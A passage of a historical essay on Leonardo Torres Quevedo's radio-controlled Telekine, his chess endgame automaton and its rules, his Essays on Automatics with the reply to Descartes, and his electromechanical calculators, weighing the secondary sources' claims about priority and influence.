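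The radio signal only has to be strong enough to operate the electromagnet, because the battery powers the rudder. A safety device stops the vehicle's motor if something breaks or no signal arrives for a set time.

Counting pulses is a slow way to send orders. The prototypes could carry out up to 19 different actions, so the longest order took 19 pulses, or almost ten seconds at two pulses a second. Five on-or-off signals have 32 combinations, enough to cover all 19 actions. However, as Pérez Yuste and Salazar Palma explain, the receiver had no clock to show where one signal ended and the next began. Without one, it could not have distinguished two "offs" in a row from one long silence, a problem that counting pulses avoids.

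Sending orders as pulses has its own weakness, since one missing or extra pulse changes the order. Torres Quevedo knew that an enemy could interfere by sending signals, and he hoped to prevent this by tuning the receiver to one transmitter.

### Trials, refusal and disputes

The trials began in 1904 on the Beti-Jai court, where an electric tricycle responded to commands from 20 to 30 metres away. It went forwards and backwards, turned, stopped and started again. A boat on the lake of the Casa de Campo, a park in Madrid, responded at up to 250 metres. González de Posada and González Redondo date the lake trials to the spring of 1906, but they must have begun by early 1905, because the mayor of Bilbao watched one and then raised money for trials in his own city.

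The Bilbao trials used an electric boat called the *Vizcaya*. After a private test in March 1905, Torres Quevedo gave a public demonstration on 7 November from the balcony of a yacht club. He steered the boat, with eight people on board, from more than two kilometres away. He repeated the demonstration in September 1906 for King Alfonso XIII and a large crowd.

By then he had lost his most likely customer, the Ministry of the Navy. He had asked it to pay for trials with torpedoes, and the minister refused in May 1906. According to Pérez-Yuste, the minister argued that the money would be wasted because others were already running similar experiments in France.

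The airship trials did not keep the Telekine project going either. In August 1906 Kindelán reported from Guadalajara that the engine ran well but that he was not satisfied with the remote starting. González Redondo and González de Posada take his letter as proof that Torres Quevedo still meant to control the airship by radio. In 1908 the engines were stopped by a cable, which suggests that he had not succeeded.

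Two disputes over priority followed. In July 1906 Torres Quevedo wrote to a French electrical society, claiming that he had anticipated the apparatus used by the French engineer Devaux in naval trials at Antibes. The society would not print his claim, so he published the correspondence in the Madrid Academy's journal. In January 1907 another Frenchman, Gustave Gabet, presented a radio control device with a delayed contact to the Paris Academy. Torres Quevedo objected that he had patented the same principle, and the Academy accepted his claim and published it in May.

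### Tesla's boat and the claim to be first

Nikola Tesla showed a radio-controlled model boat in New York in 1898, four years before the first Telekine patent. Engineers in Britain and Sweden had also patented ways to steer torpedoes by radio by then. García Santesmases is therefore wrong to call the Telekine the world's first apparatus for radio control, and González de Posada and González Redondo make almost the same claim.

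In 2004, Pérez Yuste and Salazar Palma dismissed Tesla's work as closer to a wireless telegraph than to true remote control. Pérez-Yuste's 2008 article is fairer and gives enough detail to compare the systems. Most early systems had two states, with the rudder turning one way while a signal arrived and the other way when it stopped. Tesla's boat had three, since its rudder could turn right, turn left or stay still. The operator reached a course by trial and error, turning the rudder one way, stopping it, and turning it back. He could not separately control the engine, which stopped whenever the rudder turned more than 45 degrees from the centre and started again when the rudder came back.

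With the Telekine, the operator could directly choose any of up to 19 actions, such as setting the rudder and the engine speed independently, switching on a light or raising a flag. Torres Quevedo's contribution was therefore a general method of radio control, in which the number of signals selects the command and a delayed contact prevents the receiver from acting too early. The IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, recognised the Telekine as a historic milestone in 2007.

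### From the Telekine to automation

On the last page of his *Essays on Automatics* (1914), Torres Quevedo wrote that "the study of the Telekine" had led him to automation. While building several models, he had seen how easy electromechanical parts made such work and thought of using them in calculating machines. He also called the Telekine an automaton, because it had to take several circumstances into account to interpret its orders.

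The mechanism supports his view, because every pulse is the same and its effect depends on how many came before it. The position of the switch is thus a simple memory, and the machine responds to both the current pulse and earlier ones. He later called this ability discernment. The switch also moves in separate steps, so the Telekine, unlike his algebraic machines, is digital.

He wrote this account about a decade after the first Telekine, so he may have made his progress seem more direct than it was, but the dates support him. The calculating machines he published before the Telekine were purely mechanical, and he first presented a plan for electromechanical ones in Argentina in 1910.

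Even people who knew his work well did not expect the change. Arrillaga, a senior official, had helped him get his first state grant and had replied to his 1901 address. The state had set up a laboratory for Torres Quevedo's studies in mechanics, and at the presentation of the Echegaray Medal in 1916, Arrillaga admitted that he had not foreseen Torres Quevedo moving from them to automation with such determination.

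### The Laboratory of Automatics

That laboratory grew out of a public campaign. In 1906 the Ateneo, a cultural society in Madrid, devoted most of an issue of its journal to Torres Quevedo's inventions and asked the government to give him a laboratory of applied mechanics. According to ITEFI, the supporters included the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the novelist Emilia Pardo Bazán and the painter Joaquín Sorolla. The Ministry of Public Works founded the Laboratory of Applied Mechanics on 22 February 1907, with him as director, and later renamed it the Laboratory of Automatics. It was set up to design and build machines and scientific apparatus for industry and teaching.

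The Centre for Aeronautical Research continued alongside it. After Astra took over the cost of the airships in 1910, Torres Quevedo offered the services of both institutions to the whole Spanish state. He also proposed an association to coordinate the laboratories that different ministries had set up around the country.

The workshop, in the Palace of Industry and the Arts in Madrid, made instruments for many Spanish scientists. González de Posada and González Redondo list several microtomes for Cajal, used to cut tissue into very thin slices; an X-ray spectrograph for the physicist Blas Cabrera; a magnetograph for Gonzalo Brañas; and a seismograph for Eduardo Mier. The workshop also built a telegraph for Miguel Santano that could send messages in both directions at once. González de Posada and González Redondo say it saved the state millions of pesetas, but give no accounts to support the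 figure.

Cabrera worked in the laboratory from 1909 while organising his own physics laboratory. He later succeeded Torres Quevedo in several of his posts and became the leading representative of Spanish science abroad.

After Spain became a republic in 1931, the government used the Laboratory of Automatics as the basis for a national foundation for scientific research, intended to connect applied science with industry. By then, Torres Quevedo was withdrawing from work. In the years after his death, the state created an institute in his name to design and make instruments and to study mechanical, electrical and electronic problems. Today's ITEFI developed from that institute.

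## The chess automaton, the Essays on Automatics and the calculators

The best-known product of the Laboratory of Automatics is a machine that plays a chess endgame. Torres Quevedo built it to support a general claim about what machines can do, which he set out in his *Essays on Automatics*. He later built calculators for the same purpose. All these machines used electromechanical methods he had learnt from the Telekine.

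### The first chess automaton

The machine plays the endgame as White, with a king and a rook, against a person who has only the black king. Torres Quevedo had built it by 1912, and González de Posada and González Redondo date its first public showing to 16 June 1913, at a Spanish scientific congress in Madrid. In 1914 he showed it at the mechanics laboratory of the Sorbonne in Paris. *El Ajedrecista*, an online encyclopedia article about the machine, places the 1913 showing in Valladolid, probably through confusion with a lecture he gave there in October 1915.

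Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess "automaton" in the eighteenth century, but it had a human player hidden inside. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, therefore accepts the common belief that Torres Quevedo's chess automaton was the first real one.

The board stood upright and the pieces were pegs, according to Hackaday's *The Chess Computer From 1912* (2023). Each piece had a metal mesh at its base. When the player plugged the black king into a square, the mesh closed an electric circuit that indicated its position. Mechanical arms then moved the rook or the white king. Lamps signalled check and checkmate, and another lamp lit if the player made an illegal move. After three illegal moves, the machine stopped playing.

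Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the machine's starting position as king on a8 and rook on b7. The player could put the black king on any of the 48 squares in rows 1 to 6.

### The rules and why they win

The French writer Henri Vigneron described the mechanism in the magazine *La Nature* in 1914, and *El Ajedrecista* gives the rules from his account. The rules treat columns a to c as one zone and columns f to h as another. The machine goes down the following list and makes the first move that applies.

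| Position | White's move |
|---|---|
| The black king is in the same zone as the rook | The rook crosses the board to column a or h |
| The rook is more than one row from the black king | The rook moves one row towards it |
| The kings are more than two rows apart | The white king moves one row towards the black king |
| The kings are two rows apart and an odd number of columns apart | The rook steps sideways, between a and b or between g and h |
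| The kings are two rows apart and an even number of columns apart | The white king moves one column towards the black king |
| The kings are two rows apart in the same column | The rook moves one row towards the black king and gives check |

A sample game in *El Ajedrecista* uses every rule within eight moves. It starts from a different position, with the white king on f2, the rook on a4 and the black king on b6, so White drives the black king up the board instead of down.

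| Move | Position | White plays | Black's king goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rook and black king in the same zone | Rook to h4 | c5 |
| 2 | Kings three rows apart | King to f3 | d5 |
| 3 | Kings two rows and two columns apart | King to e3 | d6 |
| 4 | Rook two rows from the black king | Rook to h5 | c6 |
| 5 | Kings three rows apart | King to e4 | d6 |
| 6 | Kings two rows and one column apart | Rook to g5 | c6 |
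| 7 | Kings two rows and two columns apart | King to d4 | d6 |
| 8 | Kings two rows apart, same column | Rook to g6, check | d7 |

The rook attacks every square on its row, so the black king cannot cross it. The black king can attack the rook only from nearby columns, and the zones are just wide enough for the rook to leave in time. When the kings face each other with one row between them, the white king covers the three squares in front of the black king. A check from the rook then forces the black king back a row, as at move 8.

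Moving the rook sideways passes the turn to Black without giving up the row. Black then has to move the king, which either retreats or changes the number of columns between the kings from odd to even. Black can put off the face-to-face position, but the white king keeps closing in and eventually traps the black king against the side of the board. White never gives back a row. On the last row the black king has nowhere to retreat, so the check is checkmate. In the sample game this happens at move 21.

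Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The machine, playing White, chooses each move from the current position alone and does not search for the quickest win, though a perfect player needs no more than 16 moves. Black can gain time by attacking the rook, which forces White to spend a move taking it across the board, and then running away from the white king. This can make White spend ten moves on gaining one row, and White has six rows to gain from the machine's starting position. Hackaday gives 63 moves as the maximum. The Chess Programming Wiki, citing the chess writer David Levy, says that the machine always wins in fewer than fifty, which cannot be right if Vigneron's rules are complete.

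Torres Quevedo's son Gonzalo built a second machine under his father's direction and finished it around 1920. It uses the same rules as the first, but electromagnets under the board move ordinary-looking pieces and a gramophone announces checkmate. *The Chess Player*, the Torres Quevedo Museum's account published on Google Arts & Culture, describes the second machine as no real improvement as an automaton.

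In 1951 the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower lost to the chess automaton in Paris. The result did not reflect his skill, because he had only a king, which cannot win, and the automaton's rules always lead to checkmate if nobody claims a draw.

### The argument of the Essays

Torres Quevedo published the *Essays on Automatics* in the journal of the Madrid Academy of Sciences in January 1914. He wrote that people generally believed machines could take over a worker's manual operations but never those that require mental faculties. He set out to show, "from a purely theoretical point of view", that one can always build an automaton whose every act depends on certain circumstances, following rules that the builder can choose freely during construction.

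Such an automaton needs four things:

- **Senses**, such as thermometers, compasses and pressure gauges, which respond to the circumstances that matter.
- **Limbs**, meaning the machines that carry out the operations.
- **Energy**, from a source such as batteries, running water or compressed air.
- **Discernment**, the ability to select an operation from present impressions and sometimes past ones.

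Torres Quevedo called discernment the main object of automatics, his proposed new branch of the theory of machines. He thought the existing theory covered only automata that circumstances govern continuously. His example was the self-propelled torpedo, which uses a pendulum and a chamber of compressed air to stay at a set depth. If the torpedo tilts, the pendulum moves relative to the hull. If the torpedo sinks or rises, the change in water pressure moves a wall of the air chamber. Fixed linkages connect the pendulum and the wall to the horizontal rudder, so every small movement of either one shifts the rudder by a corresponding amount.

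González de Posada and González Redondo call this "his" torpedo and say the Spanish Navy did not accept it. However, the Navy had turned down the Telekine, not a torpedo, and the British engineer Robert Whitehead had introduced depth control by pendulum and water pressure in the 1860s.

In the other group, circumstances act suddenly, and the automaton has to change the connections between its parts at a particular moment. The chess automaton works this way because moving the black king by one square can change White's reply from a king move to a rook move. Torres Quevedo knew of no systematic study of such machines.

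Torres Quevedo proposed a general electromechanical method for building automata. Each of the automaton's senses moves a switch, and each combination of switch positions sends current to a different electromagnet, which starts an operation. Three switches with four positions each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so 64 electromagnets give each combination its own response. To make the response depend on past impressions too, the builder can add switches that stay where earlier signals left them, as the Telekine's switch does.

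This establishes his claim for any task in which the automaton has to distinguish a limited number of circumstances and the builder knows the right action for each. It doesn't address cost, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as the builder adds switches. It also doesn't apply to tasks whose rules nobody can state.

The *Essays* do not mention the chess automaton, although Torres Quevedo had already built it. He connected the two in 1914, when he told a Spanish magazine that his thesis had lacked a demonstration and that he had found one in the chess player.

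### The reply to Descartes

In *Discours de la méthode* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes accepted that a machine might pass for an ape or another animal that lacks reason. He thought a machine might even utter words, but could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever people said to it.

Torres Quevedo replied by extending his system of switches. He imagined a machine with thousands or millions of switches, each with a position for every letter, digit and punctuation mark. Setting the switches would spell out a question, and each question would send current to its own electromagnet, which would start a phonograph on which the builder had recorded the answer. He admitted that preparing all the questions and answers would not be simple, but he thought it would not be much harder than building an artificial ape good enough to fool naturalists, which Descartes had been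 willing to imagine.

The number of possible messages is a reason to doubt that comparison. With thirty symbols, there are 30¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, possible messages of ten characters. Recording an answer to each, at one per second, would take about 19 million years. Most of these strings are nonsense and could share a single reply, but each extra character multiplies the total by thirty, and ten characters are too few for most questions. In a real conversation, the right answer also depends on what the speakers said earlier, so the machine would need an entry for every possible conversation up to that point. The machine is possible in principle for messages of limited length, which is all his theoretical argument requires, but nobody could build one for ordinary conversation.

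Torres Quevedo wrote that Descartes must have supposed that an automaton would have to reason in order to answer reasonably, whereas "it would be its builder who thought for it in advance". His reply shows that a sensible answer does not prove that the machine reasoned when it gave the answer. He did not say that the machine would think, and his reply does not show that no machine could think, or that a machine could answer a question its builder had never considered. *Scientific American* reported in 1915 that he likewise did not claim that the chess player thought, but wanted people to define better where thought is really necessary.

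The philosopher Manuel Garrido (2003), in *El autómata con discernimiento de Torres Quevedo*, compares the *Essays* with two later works. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation, and predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Garrido thinks Turing's model imitates human thought in isolation from the world, while Torres Quevedo's imitates human action, because his automata have senses and limbs. This contrast holds for the general theory in the *Essays*, but the answering machine only receives text and plays recordings, so it is as isolated as Turing's.

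Garrido also compares Torres Quevedo's machine with a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a closed room answers questions in Chinese without understanding the language. In Garrido's version, the person looks up each question in a numbered list and hands out the matching answer, and Garrido calls the machine an exact reproduction of the room. The machine closely matches that version, but the person in Searle's original follows a program of rules for manipulating symbols, which can do far more than look up stored answers. Searle wanted to show that giving correct answers does not amount to understanding, while Torres Quevedo wanted to show that a machine could give them.

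### A design for calculating without help

Torres Quevedo's main example of his method in the *Essays* was the "analytical machine", a machine that performs any calculation, however complicated, without human help. The term came from the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who began designing his Analytical Engine in the 1830s. Babbage planned a mechanical computer that would store thousands of numbers and take its instructions from punched cards, but he had assembled only a small part of it when he died in 1871.

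Torres Quevedo had also started with mechanical solutions and found the difficulties "absolutely invincible". He wrote that someone else might succeed where Babbage had failed, but that it would be rash to try without new mechanical principles, and that he had none. He used electromagnets and switches instead.

He worked out a complete design for a machine to calculate a(y − z)² for successive sets of values. Randell describes its main parts as electromechanical devices that store the decimal digits, built-in tables that supply the results of arithmetic on them, a device that compares two quantities, and a rotating cylinder that carries the program as a pattern of conducting areas on its surface. As the cylinder turns, these areas close circuits and start the operations in order.

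The program includes conditional branching, which means that the next step can depend on an earlier result. The formula gives a simple reason to need it. The square of a difference is the same whichever number is larger, but a machine that works only with positive numbers must subtract the smaller from the larger. For a = 3, y = 12 and z = 17, the calculation could run as follows:

1. Compare 12 with 17 and find that z is larger.
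2. Take the branch that calculates z − y, which gives 5.
3. Multiply 5 by 5 to get 25.
4. Multiply 25 by 3 to get 75.
5. Print 75 and signal that the calculation is complete.

If y were larger, the machine would take the other branch at step 2. Torres Quevedo wrote that at such a point the automaton proceeds like an intelligent being that follows certain rules. He admitted that the example was very simple but considered the method completely general. Changing the formula would still mean changing the cylinder, whereas a user of Babbage's machine would only have needed to supply new cards.

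The *Essays* also contain a compact way to write very large and very small numbers. Torres Quevedo wrote 2435.27 as 243527; 4. The first part holds the significant digits, which the reader treats as 0.243527, and the second part is the power of ten that multiplies them:

0.243527 × 10⁴ = 2435.27

In the same way, 0.0243527 becomes 243527; −1. A machine can handle numbers of very different sizes while always storing six digits and a small exponent. Computers now use this principle, called floating-point arithmetic. Randell believes Torres Quevedo was the first to propose it and notes that he did so almost in passing.

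### The calculators of 1914 and 1920

Randell considers the design theoretical rather than practical, as Torres Quevedo did, but several working models followed. The first may have been a small demonstration machine of 1914 that calculated p × q − b. Randell does not know how well it worked. A 1916 list of Torres Quevedo's apparatus includes two finished demonstration devices (an electromechanical arithmometer and an automatic multiplier) and an "arithmetic automaton" still under construction. González de Posada and González Redondo think the automaton may have become the calculator he showed in Paris in 1920.

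The occasion was the centenary of the arithmometer of Thomas de Colmar, the first practical calculating machine. Torres Quevedo said that his machine used the same principles but that all its movements were automatic. Electric wires connected the calculating unit to a typewriter, which could stand some distance away. The operator typed a calculation, and the machine worked out the result and typed it on the same typewriter. For 365 × 256, it typed 93440.

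The machine could add, subtract, multiply and divide. Division best shows why it needed to compare numbers, as the historian of technology Herbert Bruderer explains in Communications of the ACM. It compared the divisor with the remainder, and its next step depended on which was larger. To divide 17 by 5, for example, a machine can subtract 5 repeatedly, leaving 12, then 7, then 2. Because 2 is smaller than 5, it stops after three subtractions, and the first digit of the answer is 3. On an ordinary calculating machine of the time, the operator had to judge when to stop. García Santesmases credits Torres Quevedo with the first automaton able to compare two numbers of several digits.

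González de Posada and González Redondo go further and say that this machine could count as the first computer in the modern sense, because it had an arithmetic unit, a control unit, a small memory and a typewriter for output. The parts are comparable, but modern computers can run any program that a user gives them, while this machine was an automatic calculator that carried out single operations from the keyboard by procedures fixed in its construction.

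### Randell's assessment

The 1914 design and the working calculator convince Randell that, with a practical need, the motivation and enough money, Torres Quevedo could have built an electromechanical computer for general use over two decades ahead of his time. The evidence supports this for arithmetic and branching, since the calculator performed the four operations and chose its next step by comparing numbers. It is weaker for storage, because he never built a machine with a large memory.

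Torres Quevedo apparently did not intend to sell the calculator. In his 1920 paper he explained that he had built it, like the chess player before it, to prove by experiment the claim he had made in the *Essays*.

Randell also finds that Torres Quevedo's work "had little discernible effect" on the developments that led to the modern computer. Torres Quevedo wrote in Spanish and French, and Randell wonders what might have happened if English-speaking engineers had known his papers better. The American Howard Aiken started from Babbage's ideas and IBM's punched-card machines when he began the Harvard Mark I, a large electromechanical calculator that ran programs, in 1937. Even the chess automaton was unfamiliar abroad. The Spanish mathematician Pedro Puig Adam recalled that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed chess-playing machines as a future possibility in *Cybernetics*, apparently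 unaware that one had existed for more than thirty years. Gonzalo demonstrated the automaton to Wiener in 1951.
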